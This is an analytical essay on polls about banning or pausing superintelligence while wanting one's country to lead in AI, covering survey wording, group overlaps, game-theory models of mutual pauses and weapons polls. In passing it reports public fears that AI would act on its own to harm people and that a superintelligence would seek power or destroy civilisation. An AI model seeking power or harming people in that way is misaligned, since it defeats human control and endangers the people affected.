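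In Pew's poll, more men than women considered leadership extremely or very important (50% and 36%), while in the AIPI poll more women than men preferred the ban (68% and 58%). But men and women in the AIPI poll were almost equally likely to prioritise keeping AI from enemies and maintaining the country's advantage (72% and 71%), and to agree that companies should show control before building AI smarter than humans (83% and 82%). Women may care as much as men about keeping powerful AI from hostile governments, but less about being first.

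The two views are also more common in different parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, considered leadership in AI extremely or very important. Some of the apparent contradiction may therefore be disagreement between the parties, but not all of it, because in the AIPI poll at least 49% of Kamala Harris voters and at least 26% of Donald Trump voters preferred the ban and also prioritised keeping AI from enemies and maintaining the advantage.

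High support for both views among older people doesn't by itself show that the same people hold both. Assuming that it does is the ecological fallacy, drawing conclusions about individuals from figures for groups. The inference is safe only when the two shares add up to more than 100%, so that some people must hold both views, as is true of voters aged 65 and over. Among voters under 35, the people who prefer the ban could be mostly those who care least about strategic advantage, or they could include nearly everyone who cares about it.

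Even large differences between groups barely change the expected overlap. If the two views in the AIPI poll were unrelated across the whole sample, 45% of voters would hold both. If they were unrelated within each age group, and the groups differed as much as they do in the table, 46% would. The overlap depends much more on whether people who want a ban are more or less likely to want their country to lead than others of the same age, sex and party, and group totals can't show that.

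### The count that would settle it

A pollster could settle premise 3 by asking the same sample about a pause and about leadership, then publishing the share of people who gave each of the four combinations of answers. The pause question should have people choose between positions, and the leadership question should separate people who care a lot from those who care a little. A third question, on whether a pause would make the country lose its lead, would give eight combinations. Only people who support a pause, want their country to lead, and believe a pause would end that lead could be contradicting themselves.

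Several organisations already have the survey answers needed for a simpler count of people who hold both views. Bryson Gillette could count how many of its respondents both supported the pause and called competition a good reason to build superhuman AI. Gallup could count how many of its respondents supported both rules for AI and national leadership in it, and has already compared trust in AI between supporters of rules and supporters of speed. Among people who wanted to keep the rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed.

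The most promising source for outside researchers is the Associated Press and NORC poll, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel. Its web page lists public use files, which normally contain each respondent's anonymized answers, but Labow gives no joint count. Ortutay and Sanders report separate totals for thinking AI is moving too fast (64%) and for competing with China (slightly under half), so the overlap could be anywhere from about a tenth of adults to nearly half. The individual answers would narrow that range to a single figure, but thinking AI is moving too fast is a weaker view than wanting it halted.

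## Whether "superintelligence" and "AI" name different things to respondents

Premise 4 is that halting development means giving up the lead. The simplest reason to reject it is that people may oppose superintelligence but want their country to lead in useful AI, such as chatbots and medical software. Similarly, someone can oppose human cloning and want their country to lead the world in biotechnology.

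The explanation works only if respondents think of different things when a pollster describes superintelligence and when a pollster just says "AI". Their wish to lead must also cover only useful AI, not being first to superintelligence. Finally, it must be possible to halt superintelligence without falling behind in everything else, which depends more on engineering and law than on public opinion.

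### What respondents had to go on

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey read detailed descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. The examples of expert-level AI included running scientific projects from start to finish without human guidance, treating patients as well as specialist doctors and carrying out business plans that last several years. The examples of superhuman AI included making discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI systems.

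Questions about leadership usually don't include such a description. RAND, Pew and Gallup referred only to "AI", so respondents had to decide what that meant. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults to describe in a few words the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%).

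A typical respondent therefore probably isn't picturing superintelligence when rating the importance of US leadership in AI. This only weakly supports the explanation that the two terms name different things to respondents, because most people named something other than chatbots, and a question that mentions China could bring weapons to mind. Gallup also asked about having more advanced AI than other countries, which points towards the most capable systems.

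### Expert-level and superhuman AI compared

If people objected to superintelligence in particular, they should be much more relaxed about less advanced AI. Bryson Gillette asked the same respondents to choose a position on each level of AI.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Wait for proof that it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
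| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Ordinary commercial development, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Outright refusal is nearly twice as common for superhuman AI as for expert-level AI, so respondents did notice a difference. But the two restrictive positions add up to 57% for expert-level AI, as the Future of Life Institute points out, and 64% for superhuman AI, a gap of only 7 points. The share content for companies to go ahead is nearly the same for both.

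Bryson Gillette also reports how individuals combined their answers, which is rare. Of the 64% of adults who took a restrictive position on superhuman AI, 18% were ambiguous about expert-level AI or content for it to go ahead. This group is about 12% of all adults (0.18 × 64%). Around half of all adults took a restrictive position on both.

People who know more about AI don't seem to distinguish more sharply between expert-level and superhuman AI. Among high scorers on the survey's knowledge questions, 71% took a restrictive position on expert-level AI and 72% on superhuman AI. The gap was 6 points among moderate scorers and 4 among low scorers. High scorers might think expert-level AI would soon lead to superhuman AI, although few respondents overall expected that.

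Respondents also wanted the same institutions in charge of expert-level and superhuman AI. International scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places for both, and the companies building the technology came fourth. But respondents who were ambiguous about superhuman AI tended to favour national regulators for it, while being willing to leave expert-level AI to technology companies.

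On average, 68% of respondents called each listed benefit of expert-level AI a good reason to develop it, compared with 60% for superhuman AI. The average for the risks was less than 3 points higher for superhuman AI. Some of the difference in benefits comes from the lists having different items. Curing diseases was the most popular benefit of expert-level AI, with 83%, while ending "disease, aging, and death" got 58% for superhuman AI. Some people who want cures presumably don't want to abolish death, whether with expert-level or superhuman AI.

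Both lists included competing with other countries, in the same words, and 60% called it a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% for superhuman AI. This doesn't fit the explanation well, because if people wanted to lead only in useful AI, far fewer should have called competition a good reason to build superhuman AI. People can accept a reason to build something without wanting it built, but of the results here, this one comes closest to showing whether people want their country to be first to superintelligence.

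Most people who object to superhuman AI, then, also object to less capable systems. "Superintelligence" and "AI" could still name different things to respondents if they object only to AI above some lower level, and the AI they want their country to lead in is closer to the chatbots in Pew's survey than to AI as good as human experts. But a halt that also covered expert-level AI would leave a country much less AI to lead in.

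### Slowing AI and stopping it

People aren't content with AI as they know it, although they should be fairly content even with the line that low. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers come from the same February survey in which chatbots were the most common first thought. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% felt more excited than concerned.

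But thinking that AI is moving too fast is different from wanting it stopped. Like Quinnipiac's poll, the September 2026 CBS News poll found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

People may therefore want AI in general to slow down and superintelligence to stop, at least for now. That position is consistent, but it does less to answer premise 4, because a country that also slows its ordinary AI could lose ground in the kind of AI in which people want it to lead.

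The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed suggests that people who support slowing AI development also tend to support bans on AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and sentient AI. Its 1,099 respondents rated their agreement with statements about slowing and about bans from 1 to 7. Average support was 4.8 for slowing and 4.7 for bans, and the correlation between the two was 0.64.

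Measurement error lowers correlations. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities, which were 0.77 and 0.79:

0.64 / √(0.77 × 0.79) ≈ 0.82

People who want AI slowed thus mostly want the most advanced kinds banned, although habitual agreement could account for some of the correlation.

Support for slowing AI development and support for bans differed in ways that fit the explanation. People with more exposure to AI were less supportive of slowing development, but no less supportive of bans. Trust in AI companies was less strongly linked to opposing bans than to opposing a slowdown, and its link to opposing bans disappeared once Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk. Familiarity and trust may make people more comfortable with the AI industry without making them any keener on machines smarter than humans.

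### The uses people accept

People also judge AI by what it is for and who has the final say. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 64% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% a year earlier. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports Public First polls in which 37% of Americans supported using AI to diagnose patients. Support rose to 70% if a human doctor double-checked the diagnosis, but two thirds were opposed if patients had no choice.

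The title of Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) distinguishes using AI from putting it in charge. In its August survey, 59% wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Concern about control could explain why opinion differed so little between expert-level and superhuman AI. The survey described both as acting with little human direction. If people object to autonomy more than to intelligence, they could reject both and still want their country to lead in AI that people control. The survey can't separate objections to autonomy from objections to intelligence, because it didn't describe a highly intelligent system under human direction.

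Attitudes to different uses of AI are correlated, however. In March, CBS News (2026) found that people who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. Opinions about a particular use probably reflect, in part, a general feeling about AI.

### Superintelligence and research bans in earlier polls

Pollsters began to ask about advanced AI separately from AI in general well before chatbots became popular. Zhang (2019) found mixed support among Americans for developing "high-level machine intelligence", an older term for AI that can do most human work. Respondents expected it to do more harm than good.

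Public First's 2024 polls show the sharpest contrast between views of superintelligence and views of AI in general. 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, while 47% thought one would be likely to seek power for itself and 40% that it would try to destroy human civilisation. Yet only 22% wanted an immediate ban on new AI research, and 35% called such a ban a bad idea. It was one of only three policies on a long list that more people called a bad idea than wanted immediately.

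If both results hold for the same population, at least 55% of Americans neither called superintelligence a good idea nor wanted an immediate research ban (77% + 78% − 100%). The distinct-objects explanation predicts this, but the questions differed in more than their object. Someone can think a project is unwise without wanting it banned. Respondents could also say that a ban wasn't necessary yet but might be later, and Dupont and colleagues report that around half the public was open to one at some point.

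A year earlier, Rethink Priorities had found 51% support for a pause on AI research. Both polls were about AI research, so the difference between 51% and 22% probably comes mostly from the word "ban" and the option of waiting. Comparisons between polls on superintelligence and polls on AI have the same problem whenever one is about a pause and the other a ban, because the difference in policy could explain a difference in support.

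### Whether the questionnaire creates the distinction

Many of Bryson Gillette's respondents may never have distinguished between levels of AI until they read the two descriptions. The wording helped them tell the two apart. In the descriptions, proponents claimed "many benefits" for expert-level AI and critics warned of "significant risks", while for superhuman AI the benefits became "enormous" and the risks "extreme". People who see two descriptions in a row may also feel they should answer differently the second time.

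Wanting to be consistent would have the opposite effect, since someone who had just said expert-level AI should wait might repeat the answer for superhuman AI. The gap in people's real opinions could therefore be smaller or larger than 7 points. Although respondents had plenty of encouragement to treat superhuman AI as a special case, most took a similar position on both levels.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. If the usage catches on, people may hear "superintelligence" and think of ChatGPT. They might then become less hostile to superintelligence, or think that a bill to ban it would take away their chatbot.

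The order can't have affected most of the results discussed here. The Associated Press and NORC finished their interviews the day before the order, according to the dates Labow gives, and the Pew and CBS polls were earlier. But future pollsters who use the word without defining it won't know which meaning respondents had in mind.

### Whether a policy could separate them

Even if the public distinguishes between superintelligence and useful AI, a government might struggle to. The companies that sell the leading chatbots are also trying to build expert-level and superhuman AI, and they use the same general models for both purposes. A new model can therefore be both a better product for ordinary users and a step towards superintelligence.

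During a halt on superintelligence, a country could keep improving software that reads medical scans or forecasts the weather, because that software doesn't need a general model. For chatbots and other products built on frontier AI, a law would need a threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The public might accept one. In the 2023 survey, average support for a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI was 4.64 out of 7, almost the same as the 4.66 for banning smarter-than-human AI itself.

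Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit. A low limit would also hold back the next generation of chatbots, while a high one might not prevent superintelligence. If rivals ignored the limit, a country that kept to it could fall behind in some useful AI, and it would lose more if the limit were lower. People who see superintelligence and AI as different things can consistently want to halt one and lead in the other, but a government may not be able to do both.

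### An experiment that would test the explanation

A split-sample experiment could show how far people distinguish "superintelligence" from "AI". A pollster would randomly assign each respondent one of four objects: today's AI tools, "AI" with no description, expert-level AI, or superintelligence. The pollster would ask everyone whether development of their assigned object should stop until there is proof of safety, and how important it is that their country leads in it. Because respondents would see only one object, they couldn't adjust their answers to create a contrast or to stay consistent between levels.

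If the explanation is right, support for a halt should be much higher for superintelligence than for today's tools, and support for leading should be much lower. Few people in the superintelligence group should want both. If people care as much about leading in superintelligence as in "AI", the explanation fails. The group that reads only "AI" would help show what the word means to people. If most respondents think of chatbots, that group's answers should resemble those about today's tools.

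The pollster could also give half of the superintelligence group a full description with benefits and risks, and the other half a single neutral sentence. The difference between the halves would show how much of the opposition comes from the full description.

No pollster seems to have published an experiment like this. Bryson Gillette's survey comes closest, but it asked the same people about both levels and asked about national competition only as a reason to build. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like that between 57% and 64%, a pollster would need about 760 people per group, or roughly 3,000 for all four, and more to allow for weighting. For comparison, Pew Research Center's February survey (2026) had 5,119 respondents.

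## What people mean when they want their country to lead

A country leads in AI if its AI is more advanced than any other country's, however fast or slowly they are all progressing. Premise 4, that halting development means giving up the lead, is therefore true only if the halt changes which country is ahead. That depends on who stops, and at what point.

### When a pause changes the ranking

Suppose the leading country is eight months ahead, meaning that its nearest rival needs eight months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader pauses alone, it will still be two months ahead after six months, but four months behind after a year. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same for as long as they both keep to the pause.

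Countries could also agree on a ceiling and keep working below it. A mutual ban on superintelligence would do this, since it rules out one kind of AI and allows the rest. The leader would reach the ceiling first and stay there while its rival caught up, so it could lose its lead without being overtaken. Whether people would mind depends on whether they want their country to be first or just don't want it to be second.

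The American polls don't distinguish between those two wishes. RAND asked about being the world leader in AI "development and use", Pew asked about being the world's leader in developing it, and Gallup, whose question produced the 79%, asked about having more advanced AI than other countries. All three questions concern rank, not speed. RAND's is the broadest, because a country could lead in using AI without building the best models.

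### How the answer scale makes the majority

RAND's respondents rated the importance of US leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's 72% figure counts everyone who rated it above the midpoint. The full results show how much the figure depends on that cutoff.

| Lowest rating that counts as support | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 6 | 72% |
| 7 | 65% |
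| 8 | 56% |
| 9 | 44% |
| 10 | 37% |

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults and gave them answer choices in words instead of numbers. US leadership was extremely or very important to 43%. Adding the 34% who chose "somewhat important" brings the total to 77%, a large majority.

The two polls agree more closely than their headline figures suggest. Pew's 43% is almost the same as the share who gave RAND a 9 or 10, and its 77% lies between the shares who gave RAND at least a 5 and at least a 6. If opinion didn't change much in the year between the surveys, the headline figures differ because "extremely or very important" was a stricter test than 6 out of 10.

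RAND could have chosen a stricter cutoff and still reported a majority, since the median rating was 8. But five times as many people gave a 10 as gave a 9. Many respondents probably chose 10 just to say that leadership in AI was important, without considering whether it was critical to the national interest.

### Age and party

Pew's results differ more by age than by party.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
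|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |

Among people under 30, more see little or no importance in leading than see a lot. Even so, most people in every group consider leadership at least somewhat important, including 69% of Democrats. Among graduates, 50% chose the top category of importance, compared with 39% of people without a degree. RAND similarly found that men and older people rated leadership higher, and people with a high school diploma or less rated it lower.

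Some of the party gap may come from the word "leader". Pew notes that President Trump has called for global dominance in AI, while President Biden emphasised keeping the technology away from adversaries such as China. A Democrat who agrees with Biden might care a good deal about what China can do with AI but not much about whether the United States leads the world in it.

### Opportunity or rivalry

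RAND tried to find out why people want their country to lead in AI. Respondents rated how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars. RAND then checked whether these ratings were related to their other answers, controlling for sex, education and age. It found that people more familiar with AI gave US leadership higher ratings but were no more or less worried than others about China becoming the leader.

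RAND inferred two motives. It suggested that many Americans want their country to lead so that it can seize the opportunities of a new technology, and that they dislike the idea of a Chinese lead because they see China as a competitor in general, not because of fears about AI.

If that is right, it matters for premise 4, because a mutual pause would affect people with the two motives differently. Someone who mainly wants to keep China from getting ahead would lose little if both countries stopped. Someone who wants new medicines and faster economic growth might have to wait longer for them, even if their country kept its rank. An agreement with China would not resolve that person's conflict between wanting a pause and wanting progress.

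The evidence for two motives is fairly weak, though. RAND's chart shows a slight positive correlation between familiarity and concern about China, so the contrast is between a clear link and a weak one. RAND reports no test of whether the two links differ. The overall answers to the two questions are also nearly identical, with 72% giving at least a 6 on each. Many respondents may have treated them as the same question.

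RAND's reading has some merit. If becoming familiar with AI mainly led people to see it as a powerful weapon, it should also have made them more worried about China having the best AI. The contrast also can't come just from respondents who give high ratings to everything, because they would have strengthened the link between familiarity and concern about China too.

Older people care most about their country leading, although they generally use AI less than younger people and have fewer years to benefit from it. Rivalry with China, or attachment to the country's standing in the world, therefore seems a likelier reason for the age differences than opportunity.

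In the 2024 Public First polls that Dupont and colleagues describe, British respondents who wanted their country to stay at the technological frontier explained why in their own words. They mostly said it would be dangerous to let countries such as China get ahead. Some mentioned falling behind economically, and others security or not having to rely on foreign technology. This suggests rivalry is the more common motive, but respondents had just read a question that mentioned China taking the lead.

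A pollster could test RAND's inference by varying the rival. The poll would ask each respondent about one country, chosen at random from China, Japan and Britain, and how concerned they would be if it became the world leader in AI. People who want the opportunities that come with being first should mind losing the lead to an ally too. If respondents worry about China but not Japan, they mostly want China not to lead.

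### People who think China is already ahead

A freeze would preserve an American lead only if the United States has one, and many Americans don't think it does. In Pew's survey, 36% of adults said China is more advanced than the United States in developing AI. By their assessment, a freeze would keep their country behind. Only 12% said the United States is more advanced, while 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure.

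Pew found that 77% of adults considered it at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI, and 54% thought China was ahead or level. Pew doesn't report how many held both views, but at least 31% must have (77% + 54% − 100%). Because these people don't think the United States is ahead, they want it to take the lead rather than keep it, and a freeze would prevent that.

People who want the United States to lead might still support a pause. Someone who thinks China is ahead and pulling away could welcome a freeze because it would stop the gap from growing. A ceiling should appeal to them more, since it would let the United States catch up. Anyone who thinks the United States is ahead has reason to prefer a freeze, which would preserve that lead. Polls that mention only a "pause" don't show whether respondents have a freeze or a ceiling in mind.

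Beliefs about who is ahead seem to depend heavily on how the question is asked. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a Public First poll of over 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over half of Americans saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Pew's figure, from about the same month, was 12%. Pew let people answer that the countries were equal or that they weren't sure, and 51% did. If Pew had made them all choose, about three quarters would have had to pick the United States to bring its share above half. That is possible, but the wording probably mattered too. "Dominant" may make people think of large American companies, and Pew's "more advanced" of the technology itself.

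Using chatbots doesn't make people less likely to say that China is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36% of both users and non-users said so. Users were more likely to say that the United States was ahead (16%, compared with 9% of non-users), but only because fewer of them were unsure or thought the countries were equal (48%, compared with 54%).

Most Republicans don't share President Trump's view that the United States leads China in AI. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, quotes him as saying "We're leading China" on the day Pew published its results, in which 30% of Republicans put China ahead and 17% the United States. Trump is closer to the truth, since the best American models still outperform the best Chinese ones, although the gap on hard benchmarks has shrunk to a few percentage points, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in The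 Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. If more people knew that, a freeze might seem less like accepting second place.

### Britain, which cannot expect to come first

Britain is a useful comparison because it has little prospect of overtaking the United States or China. If people oppose a halt because it would keep their country out of first place, Britons should have less reason to oppose one.

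YouGov carried out the best-known British poll on the subject for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The poll surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 63% supported prohibiting AI that could improve itself recursively. The correction for agreement bias used earlier lowers the 60% to 53–58%, which is still a majority.

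ControlAI also says that 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Some of them may have wanted development slowed rather than stopped, so the 60% figure is safer to use.

As in the United States, rules were more popular than a ban. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% in the same poll would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

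Later British polls found a worried public but give less evidence on whether it wants a ban. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75% of 1,287 UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. That month YouGov also surveyed 2,911 adults for Diffusion, which studies what messages about AI work with voters. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* concludes that the public "isn't asking anyone to stop". Both Diffusion and ControlAI had a message to promote, but their results don't necessarily conflict, because Diffusion was writing about AI in general and ControlAI about AI smarter than humans.

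The evidence that Britons want to lead is thinner. No British pollster seems to have asked the question about importance that Pew and RAND asked Americans. The nearest equivalent is from the 2024 Public First polls, in which people chose between two positions. Of those polled, 39% chose developing AI rapidly so that Britain would have the world's most powerful systems, and 43% chose developing it responsibly, even if Britain had to slow down and let countries like China take the lead.

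This question combined rank with speed, so respondents could not choose to be first without also choosing to move fast. Even so, 39% wanted Britain to have the most powerful AI in the world. Only 21% in the same research thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of adults (39% − 21%) wanted the world's most powerful systems without endorsing the attempt to build superintelligence.

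The American pattern appears only partly in Britain. A majority of Britons support prohibiting AI smarter than humans, and half use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* (October 2026). But there is no comparable evidence that a majority want their country to lead in AI, and the one poll that comes close is more than two years old.

### Other ways for Britain to lead

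Politicians and business groups in Britain use "leading" in several senses, and few of them involve having the most advanced AI. As prime minister, Keir Starmer said Britain would be "one of the great AI superpowers", which allows for others. Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reports that Jakob Mökander of the institute, a think tank, considered even that ambitious. He thought Britain had a slim chance of competing with the United States and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in adopting it. CBI and Oliver Wyman's *The Adoption Decade* (2026) similarly proposes that Britain adopt AI fastest, use it responsibly and be strong in the parts of the industry that matter most to the country.

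A ban on superintelligence would hardly interfere with leadership of this kind. British hospitals and firms could keep adopting whatever AI remained legal, and a country that buys most of its frontier AI from abroad has less to lose from a ban on building more. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, similarly argues that Britain can restrict the most powerful systems without giving up growth. But adopters depend on developers, so a ban with a low threshold could hold British users back too.

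Leading can also mean getting other countries to agree. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government doesn't support the bill. For the lawmakers who signed, halting superintelligence would be a way for Britain to lead, which is the reverse of premise 4.

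Another possible aim is to avoid depending on other countries for AI, and some evidence suggests the public cares about this. The Next Web reports that in Public First's 15-country poll, people trusted models from their own country most, and more than three quarters thought it important to keep their data in their own country. But these results combine all 15 countries, and wanting to control one's data is very different from wanting one's country to lead.

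Ordinary Britons may not share any of these definitions. The 39% who wanted the world's most powerful systems evidently meant something closer to the American definition, and they would lose more from a ban than people who think of leadership as adoption or diplomacy.

The British figures allow a rough test of how much rank matters to people's views on halting. If fear of losing the lead reduced support for a halt in the United States, support should be clearly higher in Britain, which has no lead to lose. But the 60% in Britain is about the same as the American figures, which mostly lie between 58% and 67%. The British question was about a prohibition and most of the American ones were about a pause, so British support for a pause might be higher. Still, there is no sign of a large difference. The most likely reason is that most people in either country don't think about the ranking when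 a pollster asks only about superintelligence.

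## Support for a pause that depends on what other countries do

Premise 4, that halting development means giving up the lead, doesn't apply to a mutual pause that keeps the ranking of countries the same. Supporters of a pause may want their country to stop only if its rivals stop too.

### Four outcomes and two ways to rank them

Suppose there are only two countries, ours and a rival, and each either pauses or continues.

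| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| We pause | All pause | Only they continue |
| We continue | Only we continue | All race |

Two people who support a pause and want their country to lead in AI, say Ruth and Tom, could rank these outcomes differently.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Best | All pause | Only we continue |
| Second | Only we continue | All pause |
| Third | All race | All race |
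| Worst | Only they continue | Only they continue |

Both would rather everyone paused than everyone raced, so they can truthfully say they support a pause. They would also rather their own country continued alone than the rival did, so they can say without inconsistency that leadership matters to them too.

Ruth and Tom differ only if the rival has stopped. Ruth would then keep to the pause, because that gives her the outcome she likes best, while Tom would carry on and take the lead. If the rival continued, both would want their own country to continue.

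If both countries rank the outcomes as Ruth does, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each does best to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race, so both outcomes are stable and which one occurs depends on those expectations. If both rank the outcomes as Tom does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would have preferred a mutual pause.

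Ruth still needs some confidence that the rival will pause. Suppose she values the four outcomes at 10, 8, 4 and 0, from best to worst, and thinks the rival will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 10*p* to her on average, and continuing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. With Tom's ranking and the same four values, continuing is better whatever *p* is. He would keep to a pause only if an agreement made cheating worse for him than pausing, for instance because inspectors would catch it and other countries would punish it.

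Some people would want their country to stop whatever the rival did, perhaps because they think superintelligence would be equally deadly whoever built it. Premise 4 gives them no reason to change their minds.

### What separates Ruth from Tom

The main difference is how bad they think losing control of superintelligence would be, compared with how good winning would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states. Two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

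In the model, a state that safely builds superintelligence first gets 1, and a state that safely builds it second gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both states lose *C* in a catastrophe. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing to make the system safe carries none.

The simplest case has two equally capable countries, in which a country that races against one that pauses is sure to win. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually coming first, so a mutual pause is worth 1 − *W*/2. Racing while the other pauses is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The mutual pause is therefore the better of the two when

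*C* > (*W*/2 − 0.15) / 0.15

*C* must be above about 2.3 if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and above about 1.3 if *W* is 0.7. So someone who thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning would be good ranks the outcomes as Ruth does in both cases, while someone who thinks the two are about equal ranks them as Tom does.

The full model also allows for unequal countries and for doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. That doubt makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. Roussel and colleagues find two further situations. In one, the fear of catastrophe is so great that both sides pause without needing to trust each other. In the other, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Some Americans may think their country is in the second situation, since 36% told Pew that China has more advanced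 AI. Those respondents would see the United States as the follower, which has more to gain from continuing while the other side pauses.

Whether a pause is worth supporting also depends on how long it could last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It also estimates that an agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up, so "all pause" has to cover more than two countries.

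Even then, each side has a reason to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. On this view, Ruth can support a pause without trusting the rival's intentions, but only if she believes inspectors would notice a breach early enough for her own country to respond.

### How conditional preferences show up in surveys

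Political scientists call preferences nonseparable when what a person wants on one issue depends on what happens on another. For example, a family may want a second car only if the town cuts its bus service. If a pollster asks only about the car, the family has to guess whether the bus service will continue.

In *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001), the political scientist Dean Lacy developed a theory of how such preferences affect polls. To find out who had them, he asked survey respondents what they wanted on one issue if a second issue turned out one way, and what they wanted if it turned out the other way. If the answer changed, the preference was nonseparable.

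Lacy argued that when people's preferences on one issue depend on the outcome of another, called nonseparable preferences, their answers can depend on question order. People answer the first question with the present state of the other issue in mind. That question also gets them thinking about a different outcome, so they may answer the second as if that outcome had happened. In his experiments, question order changed answers on issues where many people had nonseparable preferences, but not where most people's preferences were separable.

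Ruth could behave this way. If a pollster asks her about a pause with no introduction, she may think of the current race, with China carrying on, and say no. If the pollster has just asked whether China should pause, she may picture both countries stopping and say yes. Her ranking of the four outcomes is the same in both cases. Unstable answers about a pause therefore don't prove that people have no real opinion, one of the doubts about premise 6 (that the answers express settled opinions).

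A much older experiment shows how large the effect can be. In 1948, Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters from other countries work there and send home the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters.

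The effect also worked in the other direction. About 90% said Russia should admit American reporters when that question came first, but only 66% did after answering the one about communist reporters. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found smaller effects in the same directions. When each question came second instead of first, support for admitting communist reporters rose from 55% to 75%, and support for Russia admitting Americans fell from 82% to 64%.

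The usual explanation is that the first question makes people think of fairness, so they feel they should apply the same rule to both countries. Ruth's reasoning is slightly different, because she cares about what happens if only one side stops. But either would lead us to expect more Americans to support an American pause if the pollster first asked them about a Chinese one.

### Weapons that people want only if others have them

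The clearest evidence that people's views on AI depend on what other countries do comes from polls on weapons. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report a Gallup poll in which 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that strong support roughly doubled to 25%, and that the sample was 3,128 adults.

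Support rose by 14 points, so at least 14% of adults wanted the weapons only if other countries had them first. Most people probably gave the same answer both times, but the shift was enough to turn a plurality against the weapons into a majority for them.

A 2018 Brookings survey of adult internet users found nearly the same shift. In general, 30% supported developing AI for warfare, but 45% did if adversaries were already doing so. The political scientist Michael Horowitz also found in experiments that people were more likely to support autonomous weapons if they read that other countries were developing them. "All of a sudden those morals qualms go away," he told students in a lecture, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

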